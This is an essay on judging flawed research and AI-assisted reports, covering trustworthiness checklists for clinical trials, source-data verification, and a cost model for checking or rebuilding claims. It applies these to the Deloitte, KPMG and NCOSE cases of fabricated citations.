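A *systematic review* combines the results of all the trials of a treatment, so one false trial can affect advice to many doctors. Carlisle once wrote such a review of 737 trials of drugs to prevent nausea after surgery. Carlisle (2024) notes in *Can we trust the data?* that the review was later retracted.

INSPECT-SR is a set of checks for trials that are about to enter a review. Jack Wilkinson of the University of Manchester developed it with a large group of colleagues. The reviewer works through about twenty questions in four areas:

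1. Has anyone retracted the trial or published a concern about it, or about other work by the same team?
2. Did the researchers register the trial and obtain ethical approval, and could they have recruited that many patients in the time stated?
3. Does the paper contain copied text or figures, or contradict itself?
4. Are the results possible? For example, do the percentages match the numbers of patients, and are the groups suspiciously alike?

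The reviewer judges each area and then decides how serious the concerns about the whole trial are. Most checks need only public information, which makes them practical, but Carlisle's results suggest they will miss many trials whose faults are visible only in the spreadsheet.

A reviewer does not have to decide whether anyone committed fraud. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a critique of trials in spine research, argues that only an investigation can establish why a paper is unreliable, and that the reason matters little to readers. This is true for someone deciding whether to use a single trial, but the reason matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the author's other papers.

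*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports results from an earlier screening tool from the review group on pregnancy and childbirth. Alfirevic and colleagues applied it to 374 trials in 18 reviews and concluded that 95 (25%) should be left out. Removing them changed 14 of the reviews, and in six it made an important difference to the conclusions or their implications. The removal test works well for reviews because each trial is a separate entry in the calculation. Some of the 95 may have been sound trials with poor paperwork, because failing a trustworthiness check doesn't prove that a trial is false.

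People who write about unreliable research can misreport it. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* cites Carlisle as finding that 26% of the trials were "entirely fabricated". But that 26%, which he called zombies, also included trials that he thought incompetence had ruined.

### Checking every entry or only the critical ones

Companies that run drug trials have long paid people to visit hospitals and compare entries in the trial's database with patients' medical records. This is called *source-data verification*, and for years many companies checked every entry. In 2014, Nicole Sheetz and colleagues studied its effect in 1,168 trials. Hospitals or companies had changed 3.7% of the entries after they were first typed in, but verification had led to changes in only 1.1% of all entries. Cheaper methods, such as programs that flag impossible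 values, had led to most of the other corrections.

Checking every entry leaves a cleaner database. In 2015 Jeppe Andersen and colleagues found errors in about 0.3% of entries after full verification and about 0.5% after partial. But errors that rare, scattered over thousands of entries, seldom change a trial's result. Regulators now encourage companies to concentrate on the data that matter most, such as whether a patient was eligible and whether she survived. The NCI's audit of B-06 took a similar approach, checking five items per patient.

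Verification compares one record with another, so it catches copying mistakes but can miss a falsified original. If an auditor at St. Luc had compared the database with the altered surgical report, the dates would have matched. Poisson was caught because a second copy of the report existed.

Checking drug-trial data also yields little because trained hospital staff make few mistakes when they copy figures from a medical record. An unchecked AI may make many more. A reader can still check the critical entries first, but can't assume that the rest are as accurate as in a drug trial.

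### When removal works

The removal test worked for B-06 because the records showed which hospital had treated each woman, and because the Montreal data had not affected anything else. The treatments were fixed in advance, and Poisson's entries could not change whether a woman in another city survived.

Suppose a researcher surveys 500 people about their income, 50 of them leave the question blank, and a language model fills in plausible amounts. The paper reports an average of £34,000. If the file marks the 50 invented values, anyone can remove them and recalculate. With an average of £52,000 for the invented values, the average for the other 450 people is

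(500 × 34,000 − 50 × 52,000) / 450 = £32,000.

Without marks on the invented values, nobody can remove only those values. A reader could remove the 50 that look most suspicious, but would probably delete some real high earners and keep some invented ones.

Even if every invented value is marked, removing them may not be enough to repair a paper. The researcher might have compared ten groups of people using all 500 values, some of them invented, and written the paper about the one group whose income stood out. Removing the invented values corrects that group's average, but the researcher still chose the group using them. Someone then has to go back to the original ten comparisons, or run a new survey if no record of them survives.

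PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, was a harder case than B-06, in which the NCI could at least send auditors to the other hospitals. The researchers discovered that they had not properly randomised some of the participants. They reanalysed the data without those people, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper and published a revised one in 2018 with similar results. Ioannidis calls this rescue debatable. He worries that a serious fault in one part may be a sign of others that the shared data can't reveal, such as errors in how staff assigned patients or measured the results. He also says that nobody knows how strongly such faults cluster.

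### Papers that a generator altered

The same procedures work to different degrees for text, data and analysis code.

A reader who finds a fabricated reference in a text can remove it and ask what still supports the sentence. Publishers and authors often replace it instead. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte corrected a report for the Australian government about penalties for people on unemployment benefits, after Chris Rudge of the University of Sydney found references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o and agreed to repay part of its fee, but left the findings and recommendations unchanged. Rudge noticed that the corrected report sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

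His inference is persuasive. If an author read a real article and a model garbled the citation, correcting it should lead back to that article. An author who has to search for new support is making a new argument for the same conclusion, which may still be right but needs to be judged again.

Some texts are not worth repairing. In 2025 Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions, checked 18 of the 46 references in a Springer Nature textbook on machine learning and found that two thirds of those 18 did not exist or had substantial errors. The publisher retracted the book. A textbook contains no data to reanalyse, and readers can easily find another.

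Altered data are more serious. If the original file survives, the researchers can compare it with the altered one to see what the generator changed, then repeat the analysis without those changes. If it does not, the paper is in the same position as Surgisphere's. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a doctoral student's widely discussed paper on AI and scientific discovery, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. The university did not say how the data had come about, or that a generator had produced them, and it did not need to, because readers had nothing they could check.

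Analysis code is in principle the easiest to repair. One wrong line can falsify every table in a paper, so no table can be trusted separately. But if the raw data are sound, someone can write the analysis again without the generator and compare the answers. In practice, readers rarely get the code or the data. None of the 209 trials that Bramley and colleagues examined offered its code, and only 34 offered their data, either openly or on request. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how *Anaesthesia* has since tried asking authors for both before peer review.

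Retractions over AI content are probably a misleading guide to where the errors are, because they start with faults that readers can see. In late 2025 *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on diagnosing autism within weeks of publishing it, after readers mocked a figure with meaningless labels such as "runctitional features". If a model changed twelve patients' blood pressure readings while tidying a spreadsheet, readers would see no such obvious fault.

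The ICMJE's rule about an author's other work also needs adapting, because it applies to fraud, and an author who missed a model's mistake has usually not committed fraud. The papers to recheck are those made with the same tool and the same lack of checking, including papers by colleagues who used the same altered dataset or code. Papers the author finished before using a generator deserve about as much trust as they did before, unless the mistake turns out to be deliberate.

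## Deciding whether to keep, repair or discard the document

By this stage the reader has an estimate of the error rate, some idea of which parts the generator changed, and perhaps the result of a spot check. The reader can use the document as it is, use only the verified parts, check everything, rebuild it from its sources, or discard it. The choice depends on those findings, what the document is for, how much harm a wrong claim would do, and how much work checking would take.

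### The procedure

Checking a claim is worth the money if

cost of a wrong claim > cost of a check / (error rate × sensitivity) + cost of a correction.

Suppose a check costs £15, 5% of the claims are wrong and the checker notices 60% of the wrong ones. About one check in 33 finds an error, so the reader spends £500 on checks for each one found. If a correction costs £60, a claim is worth checking only if an error in it would cost more than £560.

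The full procedure has six steps:

1. Write down what the document is for and what a wrong claim would cost. Use the removal test to list the claims the conclusion depends on.
2. Estimate the error rate for those claims from the provenance record and any spot check. If a copy from before the generator was used is good enough, go back to it and stop here.
3. If a wrong claim would cost less than the formula's threshold, use the document as it is.
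4. Otherwise, check the claims the conclusion depends on, or rebuild them from sources if the risk after checking would still be too high. Treat the rest of the document as unverified.
5. If a check finds an error, look for its cause and check everything that went through the same step. If nobody can identify the cause, check the whole document.
6. If even the cheapest of these options costs more than the document is worth, or nobody can produce the sources, discard it.

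### A 200-claim report with two readers

Suppose a 200-claim report recommends that a town open a new bus line, and the recommendation depends on eight key claims. An official in a neighbouring town wants to use the report as background for a meeting, and would lose about £100 in time and embarrassment if a key claim were wrong. The first town's council will use the report to decide whether to buy the buses, and a wrong key claim would cost it £50,000 on average. An error in one of the other 192 claims would cost either reader £10.

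Working time costs £60 an hour. A check takes 15 minutes and a correction takes an hour. As before, 5% of the claims are wrong and the checker notices 60% of those. Rebuilding a claim from its sources takes two hours and leaves a 0.5% chance of error. The table adds the cost of the work to the expected cost of the errors that remain.

| Action | Hours | Total for the official | Total for the council |
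|---|---|---|---|
| Use the report as it is | 0 | £140 | £20,100 |
| Check the eight key claims | 2.2 | £250 | £8,230 |
| Rebuild the eight key claims | 16 | £1,060 | £3,060 |
| Check all 200 claims | 56 | £3,410 | £11,400 |
| Rebuild all 200 claims | 400 | £24,010 | £26,010 |

For example, the council should expect an average of 0.4 wrong claims among the eight key ones. Checking these claims costs £134, including corrections, and leaves an average of 0.16 wrong, for an expected cost of 0.16 × £50,000 = £8,000. The errors in the minor claims add £96.

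The official should use the report as it is, without even a spot check, because thirty checks would cost £450 and the errors are expected to cost only £136. The council should rebuild the eight key claims but not check all 200, because that would cost about £3,200 more than checking the eight and make the decision no safer.

A second checker could cut the council's total for checking the eight from £8,230 to about £3,560, nearly as low as the cost of rebuilding them. But that assumes the second checker notices 60% of the errors the first one missed, which is unlikely if both tend to miss the same kinds of error.

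### Which inputs change the answer

The best choice depends mostly on how much a wrong key claim would cost. If it would cost less than £560, the best option is to use the report as it is. Between £560 and about £6,900, it is to check the eight claims, and above that, to rebuild them.

If the error rate is below about 1.8%, checking the key claims is cheaper for the council than rebuilding them. A good provenance record can therefore change the council's decision. If it shows that people wrote all eight claims, and 1% of such claims are wrong, the council needs only to check them. For the official in this example, checking is never worthwhile, however high the error rate. But if the report saves the official five hours of reading, worth £300, it is worth using only if the error rate is below about 11%.

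Checking everything makes sense when every claim matters. A publisher might lose £1,000 in reputation for each wrong claim of any kind, which is above the £560 threshold, so it should check all 200 claims. A table of drug doses also needs a full check, because a nurse may rely on any line.

### When rebuilding is cheaper than checking

The council should rebuild claims rather than check them, because a check would miss too many errors. Rebuilding a claim usually takes longer than checking it, though in some cases it takes less work.

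Rebuilding a document can take less work than checking it when the document doesn't cite its sources. A checker who has to find a source for each claim is already redoing the research, and might as well rewrite the claim from that source. The same applies to anything a computer can recalculate. If a table contains 60 fares worked out from official figures, checking them one at a time takes 15 hours, while someone with a spreadsheet might redo the whole table in one hour. Rebuilding can also take less work when claims depend on each other so closely that each correction forces several more.

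Whoever rebuilds the text has to start from the sources, because asking the same model to write the section again produces new text that most likely has the same error rate.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte's report on the computer system behind Australia's welfare penalties is a well-documented test of the procedure, because officials have released much of the correspondence. The client was the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR).

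On 22 August 2025 a journalist asked about four cited works that did not exist or had the wrong title. Deloitte replied that day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance. Its letter, which is among the papers DEWR released, attached corrections to 11 footnotes. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation attributed to a judge that does not appear in the court's orders.

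Both problems had the same origin. In a letter published by the Department of Finance, Deloitte explained that its staff had used AI tools to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. Staff had reviewed the output but missed some of the errors. Everything the tools had handled in those two tasks was therefore suspect, even if no journalist had asked about it.

DEWR went through the final report's footnotes line by line and marked 46 of the 140 entries in its list for review, many for small faults such as a missing co-author. Deloitte's first corrections covered 11 of the 46. Checkers can also easily miss an error. Five footnotes give the same wrong number for an ombudsman's report, and DEWR's staff caught it in only three. Most of their notes are about whether a source exists and has the right details, and few about whether it supports the text.

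Whether the replacement source supported the report's statements was the harder problem. Deloitte had cited one nonexistent book in six footnotes, with various page numbers. It replaced all six citations with the same real book chapter and gave no page numbers. Janina Boughey, who co-wrote the chapter, told the Australian Financial Review (*Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote*, 2025) that the report's statements "don't seem to have been drawn from a reading of our work".

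Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September. It kept only 127 of the 141 sources originally listed, according to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported new citation errors in the corrected version. DEWR replaced that version too on 3 February 2026, noting on the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page that the update was "to address identified corrections".

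Deloitte and DEWR both say the recommendations are unchanged. Rudge, the academic who found the errors, does not think readers can trust them. The technical findings probably pass the removal test. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) notes that both versions describe poor documentation and undetected system defects. Deloitte's report also draws on interviews, internal documents and an analysis of the system's code, which don't depend on the academic references. But Deloitte also used generative AI to help with the code analysis, with DEWR's permission, and does not say in its list of changes whether anyone repeated that work. Before acting on the technical findings, DEWR would do better to have an independent programmer repeat part of the analysis than to check the footnotes again.

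The recommendations that rely on legal or academic arguments are less secure. One cited an article by Terry Carney that, according to the journalist's enquiry, argues against the kind of system it was meant to support. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic".

Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of its fee of about A$440,000. The refund was the last instalment under the contract, so it doesn't measure how much of the report was unreliable.

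### KPMG's withdrawn report

In October 2025 KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 had made-up or paraphrased details but seemed to point to real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* says that the Financial Times verified the errors.

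Correcting the references would not have repaired the report. GPTZero also judged whether each citation's likely source supported the claim, and this had little to do with whether the citation was accurate. Of the five accurate citations, only one fully supported its claim, and two did not support theirs at all. Six of the 16 citations that GPTZero classed as hallucinated led to a real source that did support the claim. In total, 14 citations had a source that didn't support the text. One of them cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI.

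KPMG removed the report from its websites and began an investigation, according to ThreatCluster's *KPMG Withdraws AI Report Amid Hallucination Claims* (2026). The report's examples of companies using AI agents proved unreliable, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what it said about them. Its summary of KPMG's annual customer survey may be sound, but GPTZero did not check every claim and found errors in passages without footnotes too. KPMG could republish the survey results from its own data. For anyone else, discarding the report is the right decision, because a free report written partly to attract clients is hardly worth checking.

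### Government policies

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI errors in official or semi-official documents. Governments and their consultants have tended to defend a document's conclusions before they finished correcting it. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that a White House report on children's health cited at least seven studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting, replaced the references and stood by the report's substance.

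Later that year, Deloitte faced similar complaints about a health report that had cost the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador just under $1.6 million (Fortune, 2025). The firm stood by its recommendations and said that AI had supported only a few research citations, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte accused once more of using AI-generated citations in $1.6 million report*. It said that it was making "a small number of citation corrections" and that these would not change the conclusions, although it was still revising the report at the time.

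These conclusions may well be right, but an outsider can't tell from the statements. A list of the recommendations that had relied on the missing studies, with whatever still supports them, would be useful. In the American dispute over teenage pregnancy grants, by contrast, correcting the references would not have saved the policy, because the judge blocked it mostly for other reasons.

### The corrected brief with more fake cases

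Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, represented a woman suing Nevada brothels. After Judge Andrew Gordon dismissed claims in the case, her lawyers filed a motion asking him to reconsider, which included citations that an AI system had invented or misreported. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the judge's order at length.

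The other side used its reply to point out the errors. NCOSE's lawyers dismissed the complaints as quibbles, and one of them later admitted that they had not read the reply. The amended motion they eventually filed still cited one case that does not exist and another that does not address the point at issue.

Those two citations supported a central argument that, under Nevada law, a contract made under threat is void from the start rather than valid until the victim cancels it. One of the lawyers told the judge that the substance of the motion held up without the two cases. Her side's new local lawyer then conceded that he could find no Nevada law to support the argument. The judge struck the filings, refused to reconsider and ordered NCOSE and the first local lawyer's firm to pay the other side's legal fees.

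Of the four examples, this is the clearest failure of the removal test. The procedure would also have taken the least time here. The lawyers could have looked up the two cases in perhaps half an hour and learned that they needed a different argument or should not file the motion.

### What a credible repair must document

Replacing the references that critics have found doesn't fix errors that the same process may have introduced elsewhere in the document. The critics' list is only a sample, usually of the errors that are easiest to find. Deloitte's first corrections had not changed 35 of the 46 entries marked for review in DEWR's list.

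The same cause may also have affected other documents. The Department of Finance asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) said that staff had not followed the proper review processes "on this occasion". An auditor would want evidence before treating the failure as isolated. The Canadian report is some evidence that it was not, though a different national firm wrote it.

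A credible repair should come with a public record of:

1. which tool the authors used, for which task and on which passages, and who reviewed the output
2. everything else that went through the same step, with separate results for whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim
3. every difference between the old and new versions
4. for each replacement source, whether the author had used it originally, and which passage supports the claim
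5. which findings depend on the changed claims, and which parts nobody has rechecked.

DEWR asked for some of this in a letter of 8 September 2025, which it has also released. It wanted a statement it could publish, setting out the corrections and how Deloitte had verified the citations. In its reply, Deloitte listed the kinds of change it had made and said that its chief risk officer had directed an independent review, but did not explain how the reviewers checked a citation. Deloitte also sent marked-up copies showing the revisions, which an outside reader would want, but the email was headed "Not for distribution".

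Without such a record, the reader should treat the reissued document as a new mixed document. A spot check should focus on claims that nobody has complained about, because the author has probably already looked at the ones that drew complaints.
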